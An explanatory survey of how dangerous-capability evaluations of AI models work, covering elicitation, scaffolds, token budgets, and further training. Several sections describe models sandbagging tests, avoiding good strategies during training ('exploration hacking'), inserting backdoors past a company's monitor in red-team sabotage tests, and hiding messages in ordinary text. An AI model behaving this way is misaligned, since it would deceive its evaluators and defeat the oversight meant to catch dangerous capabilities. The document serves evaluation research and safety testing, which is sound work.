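# Measuring what AI models can do: capability elicitation, smooth progress curves and their limits

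## What capability evaluations measure and what they are meant to show

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Developers, and in some countries government institutes, run these tests on large general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots and coding assistants. They want to find out whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, break into a computer network or do AI research with little human help. The tests look like examinations, with a set of tasks, rules for running the model on them, and a score. They differ from most AI benchmarks in where the tasks come from. Beth Barnes, who founded METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities), told Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* that her team works backwards from a threat model, an account of how something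 very bad might happen. The team works out which activities a model would have to carry out for this to happen, and turns them into tasks that it can code and run many times. This makes the tasks somewhat less realistic. For example, testers can't let a model pay a criminal gang for the use of its servers, so the task has to imitate that.

If capability evaluations show that a model fails at everything a dangerous project would need, its developer has a reason to release it without special safeguards, and a regulator has a reason to allow the release.

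### The basic terms

A model's *capability* is what it can do when it has good conditions and tries, and its *propensity* is what it tends to do when it has a free choice. For example, a model that finds a flaw in a company's login system when a tester asks for one and supplies the tools has the capability to find such flaws. Whether it would go looking for them in the middle of an unrelated job is a matter of propensity. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early and influential paper, made the same distinction between "dangerous capability evaluations" and "alignment evaluations". Either kind of evidence could in principle support a claim of safety. With capability evidence, nobody needs to know what the model would choose to do, as long as its best effort is harmless.

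Testers can seldom measure a dangerous capability directly, because the test would itself be dangerous or illegal. Instead they use a *proxy task*, a safe and scorable task that stands in for the real one. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that gets into a laboratory's servers through the network and steals the weights of a more powerful model (the numbers that make up a trained model). The proxy is to identify weaknesses in an authentication system from a list of relevant information. For the worry that a model might earn money and copy itself across the internet, the proxy is to use a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. A proxy task should be either a necessary part of the dangerous plan or something easier than the plan, so that a model that fails the task cannot carry out the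 plan. Passing the task does not show that a model could do the rest.

*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform a task as well as it can, through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. When Barnes and her colleagues at METR tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, before its release, it handled web pages badly. They expected that somebody would soon build software to fix this, so a person acted as the browser, describing pages on request and clicking where the model directed. In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) calls such easily fixed failures "spurious" bottlenecks and those with no obvious fix "real" ones. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the measured score and the score that better elicitation would have reached. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 intrusion tasks with a plain prompt and would solve 45 with a well-built *scaffold*, the program around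 a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The gap is then 25 points, but a tester who tries only the plain prompt can't observe it directly.

A *threshold* is the capability level at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical training to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

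Finally, an *inability argument* is the argument that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. Clymer and colleagues illustrate it with a diamond that a robber might steal. One might believe the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk (inability), because the robber is in jail (control), because the robber does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service vouches for the diamond's safety (deference). An inability argument has to hold even for a model with every restriction removed, just as the infant could not steal the diamond even if it were unguarded. Inability is hard to prove because, while a model can demonstrate a capability by performing the task once or twice, a developer who wants to show that the capability is absent has to rule out that the model could have done the task with some prompt, tool or training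 that nobody tried.

### From a risk to a number in four steps

Joshua Clymer, the first author of *Safety Cases*, later gave a stricter account of the procedure in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrusted models under control. He concedes that he cannot precisely separate skills from propensities, so he offers a working definition. A capability evaluation, he proposes, produces an upper bound on the score that particular models will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. A model's average score in testing would therefore not suffice, however carefully the testers computed it.

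His example is software sabotage. A company lets a model write much of its code and worries that the model will plant backdoors, which are hidden flaws that could later let an intruder in.

The developer first specifies a *risk metric*, which may be a yes-or-no outcome or a quantity. Here it is the number of backdoors the model inserts in the company's code during the deployment.

Next, researchers build a proxy task, because the developer cannot wait for a model to sabotage real products. They write software engineering problems in which a model tries to insert a backdoor without being detected by the monitoring that the company would use in practice.

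To elicit the capability, a *red team*, people who play the attacker, then prompts the model to carry out the most promising attacks they can think of. Because the red team tells the model to sabotage, the result does not depend on whether the model would do so unprompted.

The last step is to extrapolate from the test problems to the deployment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best attack gets past the monitor in at most one attempt out of 500, and that the model writes 10,000 changes a month. If every change were an attempt, the company should expect at most 20 backdoors a month. But a model that chose when to attack might succeed more often per attempt. In the study Clymer takes the example from, the researchers used statistics and game theory to reach a conservative estimate.

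In this example the monitoring is part of the test, so the resulting number bounds what the model can do under the company's controls. In the diamond analogy, it supports the claim that the robber is in jail. To support an inability argument, the red team would have to run the attacks without a monitor.

### Two things that elicitation has to bound

Clymer distinguishes two purposes for trying to get the most out of a model in a safety test. *Human-bounding* elicitation estimates an upper limit on what a human adversary could get out of the model by prompting it, building a scaffold around it or training it further. *Generalisation-bounding* elicitation estimates an upper limit on what the model might do by itself in deployment if something in its real inputs brings out dangerous behaviour that the test inputs did not.

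In both cases, the developer replaces a person or model it does not trust with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous, and measures the stand-in. For human misuse, the stand-in is the red team, and whether it is good enough depends on how its labour and skill compare with those of the likely attackers. A hundred full-time contractors outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, and each contractor is probably more skilled.

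The comparison holds for a fixed deployment, but outside researchers keep inventing better scaffolds and training methods, and no red team can match what the whole field of machine learning will produce over the coming years. Clymer proposes either forecasting these improvements or repeating the test at intervals with whatever methods have appeared since. Repeating the test requires the weights to stay on the developer's own servers, so that the developer can still withdraw a model that has become dangerous.

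When the concern is the model's own behaviour, the stand-in is another version of the model that the developer has prompted or trained to do as much harm as it can. In the sabotage test, this version has to be at least as good at planting backdoors as the deployed model would be, even if the deployed model had been *sandbagging*, that is, deliberately underperforming on the test. The developer can't judge this by counting contractors, so it needs some other reason to think that the prompting or training brought out the skill. Most of Clymer's essay is about what that reason could be. The same prompts and tools may be used to test for both human misuse and the model's own behaviour, but success at one does not guarantee success at the other, because a red team more capable than every likely criminal may still have missed an approach that the model would find by itself.

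### How developers came to rely on these tests

*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a May 2023 paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, argued that developers should test for dangerous capabilities and let the results inform decisions about training, deployment and security. The first procedure that a developer could run from start to finish came out in spring 2024.

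METR published its example protocol in March 2024 and designed it so that a small team could complete it in about a month with a few million dollars. The tasks ranged from questions that take a person a couple of minutes to projects that take several weeks, such as writing a worm that turns a network into a botnet. METR wanted a continuous, evenly spaced measure rather than a single alarm, so that a developer could see how close a model was to being dangerous and how quickly it was getting closer. The protocol covered only autonomous systems, which can do harm from start to finish without people being the bottleneck. It left out, for instance, a model that coaches a novice through making a pathogen. METR did not yet feel able to defend a full table of scores and safeguards, but it offered one very cautious rule. If a model's score corresponded to tasks that take a person less than an hour,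 a catastrophic risk above 0.1% seemed unlikely, even if the developer later scaled the model up fourfold.

Two months later the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, had made voluntary promises about safety. According to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to monitor how close their models came to those thresholds. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations agreed at the same summit to work on shared thresholds of their own.

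The signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that tie test results to decisions, which some developers already had. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes how such frameworks used evaluations at the time of writing. The method that takes the fewest resources is to compare a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model is stronger, testers can check whether it removes a known bottleneck, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. In the method that takes the most resources, testers simulate a large part of an attack, give only some novices access to the model, and measure the difference in success between the two groups.

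Few people involved expected that models' inability to cause serious harm would always be enough to argue that they were safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) would rely on this inability, but that later ones could not, because models would eventually cross the thresholds.

### The reassuring argument

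While inability does carry the weight, the case for going ahead with a model comes down to something like this:

1. Elicitation was adequate: the measured score is close to the best that the model could do.
2. Progress is smooth: the scores of earlier models predict those of later ones, without jumps or changes of pace.
3. The best models are at most mildly superhuman: where they surpass the best people, people can still check their work with some effort.
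4. Therefore the measured score, plus a margin for error and growth, bounds what this model and its near successors can do.

If that bound lies below the threshold, the developer may proceed.

To draw conclusions about a model's capabilities from its test results, evaluators must assume that the test elicited those capabilities well. Without that assumption, a model may have failed an intrusion task only because the prompt was clumsy.

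When capabilities improve smoothly, developers can use results from current models to predict what later ones will be able to do. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has described capability evaluations as closer to snapshots of present performance than guides to future development, but a developer about to train a larger model needs to know about the larger one. Smooth progress can also help reveal sandbagging. Clymer points out that a model that began to sandbag would probably fall off the earlier trend, since it would find it hard to underperform by just the amount that keeps the curve looking natural. Barnes reasoned similarly about the models of GPT-4's generation. If one of them was hiding an elaborate ability, either the ability had arrived in a sudden jump or the previous model had been hiding it too, and she found both implausible.

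Elicitation is limited for superhuman abilities because it often relies on training, which needs somebody who can recognise or demonstrate good work. Clymer suggests that general superiority over people might become a problem only when models are highly superhuman, because a person can spend a week judging or constructing an action that a model produces in five minutes. He adds that training can fall short earlier if a model surpasses people in one particular skill, such as recognising the author of an anonymous account by its style, or if its best strategy is one that people would not guess. When people cannot recognise a model's best work as good, training does not particularly push the model towards that work, and the score may stay low for that reason alone.

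The premises are therefore linked, because the points on the progress curve are elicited scores and elicitation by training depends on human judges. The argument also assumes that the testers have thought of the right dangers and that the proxy tasks adequately represent them. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list both among the core assumptions of AI evaluation, along with adequate elicitation, and want regulators to make developers defend each one openly.

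METR's protocol names four decisions that may rest on an argument from capability evaluations: whether a developer can safely hold a model's weights, which somebody might steal; whether its own staff may use the model; whether to deploy it to the public; and whether to build a bigger one. The developer has to allow for different capability gains in each case. Before training a successor with four times the effective computing power, it has to allow for the gains that increase might bring. Before publishing the weights, it has to allow for any further training outsiders might give the model, which it cannot take back once the weights are public.

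## Elicitation with prompts, tools and more computing time

All four decisions start from a measured score, and METR's 2024 protocol and its accompanying elicitation guidelines describe how to get one. The model works as an *agent* in a scaffold that lets it run a command, see the result and choose the next step, repeating this until it submits an answer or uses up its budget. Much of the testers' work is finding out why the agent fails and deciding which failures should count against the model's score.

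### From development set to test set

The testers need two sets of tasks, a development set and a test set. They may change the prompts, tools and model's training as often as they like to raise the score on the development set. They then run the finished agent on the test set, which they have not used for tuning, and report that result. If they used only one set, they might tune the agent to the quirks of those tasks and mistake the higher score for general ability.

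After each round on the development set, the testers sort the failures into spurious bottlenecks, real bottlenecks and what METR calls "tradeoffs", where a fix that helps on one task may do harm on others. For example, an agent may run out of budget because it checks every step too carefully. Telling it to hurry would fix that run but could make it careless on other tasks. The testers can stop once they have fixed every spurious failure and have either addressed all the major types of failure, or addressed the top five and found that new types keep emerging.

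On the test set, the testers count real failures as failures, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. But if the scaffold cut off part of the instructions, or the model refused on ethical grounds, they fix the fault and rerun the task, or simply count the run as a success. They do this because they want to estimate what a determined user could get out of the model, and such a user could probably remove the refusals with a little *fine-tuning*, which is further training on chosen examples.

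Each task has a budget in *tokens*, the word fragments that language models read and write. METR recommends a budget worth at least twice what a person's labour on the task would cost. For example, if a task would take an engineer four hours at $100 an hour, the agent gets at least $800 worth of tokens. METR conceded that success at twenty times the cost of labour might still be concerning, but it did not recommend going that high because agents at the time seldom made good use of much more computing time.

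An agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next with the same prompt, so a single run of each task may not be enough. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that its model is below a threshold, but after one run of every task the confidence interval still includes the threshold. The developer must then either rerun all the tasks until the whole interval lies below the threshold, or treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. The calculation must correct for early stopping, because a developer that reruns a test until it gets a good result will sometimes get that result by luck.

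Someone also has to read the transcript of every run that scored below the maximum and write down why it did. Success rates should fall from nearly 100% on the easiest tasks to nearly zero on the hardest, so METR treats low scores on easy tasks as a sign of poor elicitation. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten on repeated runs of one task, the instructions may be ambiguous or the software may be crashing. If the total score falls significantly after testers discard or redo runs they called faulty, the testers may be gaming the evaluation.

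At the end, the evaluators consider whether another team could quickly and predictably do better on the test set. They have to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and METR would ideally like a second team to try to improve it. If a developer's own team works for a month without large gains, METR regards this as moderately good evidence that nobody else will get huge gains without a large effort, though the team may still have missed a simple trick.

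METR described its recommendations as "reasoned guesses" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method. It acknowledges in *Resources*, an overview of its testing materials, that the procedure can err in both directions. Testers may dismiss a real failure as spurious and so overestimate the model's abilities. They may also underestimate them, because some limitations that better elicitation would remove never show up as a specific failure. This second error is harder to catch by reading transcripts, because a new technique could make the model reason somewhat better on every task even if the old transcripts show no obvious faults.

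### The GPT-4 experiment

To find out how much such work adds to a score, METR compared a series of agents built on different versions of GPT-4. It ran them on 195 tasks, which included repairing a faulty server, building a simple web service and answering hard science questions. Every task had a budget of 500,000 tokens, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need.

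The simplest agent could only run commands and Python code. With the GPT-4 base model, which had only been through its initial training on text, it solved 5% of the tasks. With the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained, the same scaffold solved 30%. METR then added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the agent generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one scored highest by a second model, which was trained on 8,947 human ratings. This agent solved 38%. The last two figures each had a margin of about six points either way, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

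OpenAI's post-training improved performance about as much as switching METR's best scaffold from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Testing only the base model would therefore have missed most of what GPT-4 could do as an agent. METR also concluded, more tentatively, that it is not easy to improve a model dramatically once it has been competently trained to act as an agent.

The evidence for that second conclusion is thin. METR could train the model only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and it left several obvious techniques untried. Its tasks also had little to do with dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had presumably optimised less for those, so they may still have been easy to improve. Some biases ran in the opposite direction. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 5% is probably too low. It also chose some groups of tasks because a similar agent had already solved part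 of them, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents.

METR also ran two popular open-source scaffolds of the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, with the same model. Both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent, so a tester who uses a ready-made scaffold may unknowingly lower the score.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Improvements on different tests are hard to compare, since ten more points on a mathematics exam may be much harder or much easier to gain than ten more points on a quiz. METR got round this by comparing the effect of post-training with the step from one GPT model to the next. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, turned the same idea into a unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. This is how many times more computation a developer would have needed in training to match the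 improvement from a technique without using it.

Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation C scores 40% on a benchmark, and 55% when it can use a web browser. Researchers then estimate C′, the training computation a model would need to score 55% without the browser. The browser's compute-equivalent gain on that benchmark is C′/C, so if C′ is five times C, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues worked entirely from published results, so they could often give only a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, for example, was a small model with access to a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks of factual knowledge and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The gain from the tools on those benchmarks was therefore more than 20, and the one-time extra training took about 0.1% as much computation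 as the original training. Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5. Some also increased the computation needed to run the model. Asking a model to think step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, but each answer took about ten times as much computation. Generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and submitting the one that a second model rated highest had a gain of more than 26, but took 200 times as much computation to run.

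These numbers are rough. The Toolformer estimate attributes the entire difference between two separately trained models to the tools, and the definition assumes that both models used their training computation as efficiently as possible. If GPT-3's training was less efficient than that, a smaller model could have matched it and the true gain is lower. The gains are also often narrow, whereas more training tends to help on all kinds of tasks. For example, a calculator that improves arithmetic as much as a twentyfold increase in training may not help at all with history questions.

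The survey is more persuasive about who can make such improvements. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but many more people can pay for fine-tuning at less than 1% of that cost, or write a better prompt with no training cost.

### What a change of scaffold does to a score

Evaluators have since measured much larger effects from scaffolds than METR found with GPT-4. SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix real software problems. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on it with a deliberately simple scaffold of two command shells and a file editor. The model solved about 33% of the problems. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%.

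Top scaffolds of this kind often build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for locating the bug and for writing tests, and they tend to use more computing time. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made two forecasts for January 2026. The forecast from their own simple scaffold was 54%, and the one that also included the best public results was 87%. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the forecasts were much closer, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues suspected that people had put far less effort into eliciting good performance there. A small gap between the simple scaffold and the best known one may therefore only mean that few people have looked for a better one. This is most likely on specialised tests of dangerous skills, where there is no public competition for high scores.

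The 33% and the 62.2% came from different teams with different budgets. Starace (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, running five models with three scaffolds on the same 139 questions. The GAIA benchmark tests general assistants with questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In the first scaffold, ReAct, the model alternated between thinking and acting in a plain loop. In the second, the same model took turns as planner, actor and rater of its own progress. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan before using any tools and then carried it out.

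The largest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner-actor-rater scaffold. These figures exclude runs that crashed because of a software fault between Anthropic's service and the test program. Counting the crashed runs as failures reduces the gap from 28 points to 14.

Starace predicted before collecting the data that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. Leaving out the crashed runs again, this held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, the smallest model, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so they did not shrink in this way. The scaffold hardly mattered for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at either difficulty level, so the effect seems to depend on the model family as well as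 on task difficulty.

ReAct had no text editor and a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, so part of the 28 points may come from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organises the work. Starace ran all models with extended reasoning switched off to save money. An evaluator measuring a model's best performance would switch it on, and a model that already plans at length on its own might gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan.

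Models can now build the scaffolds themselves. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to write a scaffold for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, without changing its weights. The tasks were puzzles about what the characters in a story know, believe or want. The builder had 195 sample questions with answers, which it used to test and improve its scaffold. Qian and colleagues then tested the finished scaffold on 3,900 questions. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49% without a scaffold. With one, it averaged 76% over 57 runs and scored 91% in the best run. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 62% without a scaffold. GPT-5.4-mini reached 68% even with a scaffold it wrote itself.

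However, probably not all of this is the weak model's ability. Many of the successful scaffolds used ordinary program code for part of the reasoning. In one of the four benchmarks, the answer largely depends on whether a character saw a particular change, and the best builders wrote rules for this that answered every question correctly. In such a case, the builder has solved the problem, and GPT-5.4-mini does little more than supply an input to the program.

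Whether it matters that a strong model wrote a weak model's scaffold depends on which of the two purposes in Clymer's essay the test serves. A criminal who can use both models doesn't care which one supplied the ability, so a test for human misuse should include such scaffolds. Results obtained with them are less informative about what the weak model would do by itself in deployment. More elaborate scaffolds can also lower scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started from 76%, gained only 11 points on average, and on two of the four benchmarks it did slightly worse with a scaffold than without.

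### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games. The player must discover the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with people. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had done well at commercial video games.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the model's initially low score to the official scaffold (which many developers call a *harness*). The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from only a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the scaffold dropped the oldest moves too. OpenAI changed the scaffold to keep the reasoning and use *compaction*,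 which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public set of games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only about a sixth as many tokens.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores for its models. But ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, saw an even larger difference in points when it tested GPT-6 Astra on non-public games in September 2026. Its Standard harness gives models from all companies the same minimal interface and lets them carry forward only the notes they choose to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists a score and a total cost for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. With the costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars, they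 are:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

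With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored higher with no extra reasoning than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Higher scores did not cost more money. In the Standard harness, the run with no reasoning was the most expensive, at almost twice the cost of the best run. A tester who tried only the Standard harness at low effort would have reported 17.5% for a model that can solve almost everything in the benchmark.

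If capability means what a model can do in good conditions, 99.9% is the better estimate of Astra's capability on these games. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare models from different companies, and it now publishes both results. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. The technology news site TNW reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra's 99.9% spread widely next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and admits that its own coverage made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large increase, but more than a third of the apparent jump came from the change of harness.

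Using only the neutral harness is the wrong choice for safety testing, because somebody who misuses a model will normally reach it through the developer's own products, with memory switched on.

### Larger token budgets

When METR tested GPT-4, its agents stopped improving before they had used their 500,000 tokens. Evaluators of recent models see no such plateau, at least in cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, studied this with the security company Irregular. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, newer models keep improving as their token budget grows, while older ones gain less.

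AISI found that agents solved about 8% of its short cybersecurity tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and a few tasks took as many as 50 million. With a smaller budget, the testers would have recorded these tasks as beyond the model. The newest models improved further with more than 100 million tokens. Raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens also improved performance on software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* puts the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, at around 22%.

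A fixed cap on tokens can therefore go out of date. AISI used a cap of 2.5 million tokens when it estimated how long a cyber task models can complete reliably. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks, so the tasks were too short to find the limit of what these two models can do. The cap did matter on AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into over many steps. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the cap of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that it would have improved further with more. When a model's score is still rising at the cap, its highest score is a lower bound on its ability.

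METR's rule has held up better than its observation that agents waste large budgets, because the rule sets the budget in money and so allows more tokens as they become cheaper. At an invented price of $5 per million tokens, the engineer's four-hour task from above would get 160 million tokens, more than AISI allowed on its ranges.

### When only the best attempt matters

Instead of giving an agent one long run, a user can start it many times and keep the run that worked. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

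1 − (1 − p)^k.

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. If a model succeeds at an attack on a server once in a hundred attempts, p is 0.01. A tester who runs the task five times will see no success with a probability of 0.99^5, or about 95%, and may well conclude that the model cannot do it. An attacker who runs it 300 times will succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, which is also about 95%.

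Only the best attempt matters if the attacker can easily recognise success and failed attempts do the attacker no harm. Someone trying to break into a server can often tell whether an attempt worked, but hundreds of failed logins could alert the server's owner. A novice who asks for a way to make a toxin gets little use from 300 different answers if they can't tell which one is right.

The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts across a set of tasks may solve every task one time in a hundred, in which case repetition helps a lot, or it may always solve one task in a hundred and never the others, in which case 300 attempts are no better than one. Testers have to look at the success rate on each task to tell these cases apart.

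METR's protocol scores an agent by its average over runs. METR defends this choice because most tasks in its suite are routine jobs that an agent would have to do reliably to gather resources and resist being shut down. An agent that succeeds at each job only 10% of the time will complete three in a row about once in a thousand tries, and a real plan might involve dozens. METR accepts that for a task like building a biological weapon, one success among many parallel attempts could be what matters. In that case, it would give the agent perhaps ten times the budget and let it choose between several attempts and one long one. METR did not want to base a threshold on a single success, because that depends heavily on chance and a developer could rerun the test until it got the result it wanted.

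### How much ability is still unused

Researchers disagree about how much untapped ability current models have, which some call an *overhang*. If the overhang is large, a model that scores just below a threshold may already be capable of scoring well above it.

The argument for a large overhang starts with GPT-3. People discovered most of what they now know it can do in the years after OpenAI released it, using better prompts, tools and training. Developers now replace their models so quickly that nobody studies any one of them for long. In three years, people will probably know tricks for today's models that no one knows now, so testers' failure to think of further improvements is weak evidence that none exist. Davidson and colleagues expected cheap improvements to continue for similar reasons, although they did not know how much combining several techniques would help.

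Sceptics reply that developers now train their models on many agent tasks by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training reinforces what succeeds, and that this should already have brought out most of the ability that is easy to reach. They argue that when a current model fails to fix a difficult bug, it usually seems not to understand the code, which no scaffold will cure. They can also point to METR's experiment, where considerable work on scaffolds added less than OpenAI's own post-training had. And a scaffold carefully built for one kind of task may owe its success to the builder's intelligence, as the puzzle-solving programs of Qian and colleagues did.

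Part of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different tasks in mind. The sceptics' case is strongest for programming and other work that a computer can check, since developers train heavily on it, and weaker for messy jobs with goals that are hard to score, such as running a small business for months. One suggestion is to judge a model's safety as if better elicitation could make it do as well on messy jobs as it already does on the tasks it was trained for. This gives testers a cautious estimate, but they would have to decide which messy job is as hard as which programming task, and the estimate does not account for a method that improves performance on both.

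People also disagree about computing time. Some sceptics disregard very large token budgets because they are an inefficient way to get results. That is reasonable when judging whether a model can replace an employee. Given AISI's results, it seems too narrow for a safety test, because a government or a criminal group might pay more than an employee's wage for one successful attack.

A more direct test would apply every method known today to the best models of six, twelve or eighteen months ago and check whether they reach the scores of current models. Results on ARC-AGI-3 allow a small version of this test. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score on the public games to 38.3%. GPT-6 Astra, released a few weeks after OpenAI published that result, scored above 96% on the non-public games at every level of effort with the same kind of help. The comparison is rough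 because the two sets of games differ, but better settings alone left the older model far behind the newer one.

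## Elicitation by further training

Evaluators often train a model further before they test it, partly because they may otherwise miss large gains. In METR's GPT-4 experiment, OpenAI's post-training improved performance more than METR's own work on scaffolds did. Another reason is that attackers can train a model themselves if they have its weights or if its developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

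### Three ways to train a model for a test

A *helpful-only model* is a version of a model that its developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing. The developer can make one by rewarding answers to requests that the public version refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, while scores on a set of hard science questions stayed about the same. This method takes the least effort per test because developers can use one helpful-only model to test every dangerous capability.

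In 2026, Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 to test whether the model could run an influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model refused, so its results did not measure its ability. The helpful-only version performed well below the level an autonomous campaign would need.

Helpful-only training works best on habits that appear across many tasks. In his Redwood Research essay, Clymer gives the example of a model with a general aversion to harmful work. If the developer includes a few dangerous tasks in the training, the aversion will show up there and training can remove it. A habit that appears on only one kind of task may survive, and deliberate sandbagging could be that narrow.

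In *supervised fine-tuning*, evaluators collect worked solutions to tasks like those in the test, then train the model on them so that it is more likely to produce similar ones. Experts may write the solutions, or evaluators may take them from a stronger model's successful runs. Most of the cost is in obtaining the solutions, since expert time is expensive.

Reinforcement learning needs only tasks and a way to score the model's attempts, not example solutions. The model can find strategies that no expert would have written down. However, evaluators have to run many attempts and build a reliable scorer. Reinforcement learning also can't reward a success that never occurs, so a model could in principle block it by *exploration hacking* (avoiding good strategies during training).

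### Why training on the task should remove underperformance

A developer who has trained a model on the dangerous task itself wants to conclude that the resulting score is close to the model's best. Clymer breaks this inference into three premises:

1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training signal punishes underperformance, through a lower reward or a higher loss (the measure of error that supervised training reduces).
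3. Where the signal punishes underperformance, training removes it.

Deliberate underperformance could break any of these. Clymer worries at least as much about ordinary failures, which need no scheming on the model's part.

A developer can try to make the training and test tasks alike by splitting one pool of tasks at random. This works well with thousands of tasks, but dangerous tasks are scarce. Clymer's example has ten, split into two halves of five, and only one tests whether models can collude. Half the time, that task will be in the test set, and the model will have had no training on collusion. A poor score on it could then come from a weakness that the training didn't address.

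Evaluators sometimes make the training and test sets different on purpose. For example, they may want to know whether a model could hide bad behaviour until the year 2024 appears in its prompt. Clymer thinks that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could be trained to do this, so success after such training would reveal little about what the model could do before. To avoid teaching the skill, they can train on less similar tasks. But the less similar the tasks are, the less reason there is to think that training affected whatever held the model back on the test.

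The training signal can also make a model worse at a task. Supervised fine-tuning penalises every departure from the demonstration, including departures that would have worked better. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do. An agent trained to imitate the experts would check less often and might do worse. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it rewards the result, although human graders may fail to recognise superhuman work. Reinforcement learning may also miss the best strategy when there are very many to try, such as ways to hide a message in ordinary text, and people may not guess which of them a model is good at.

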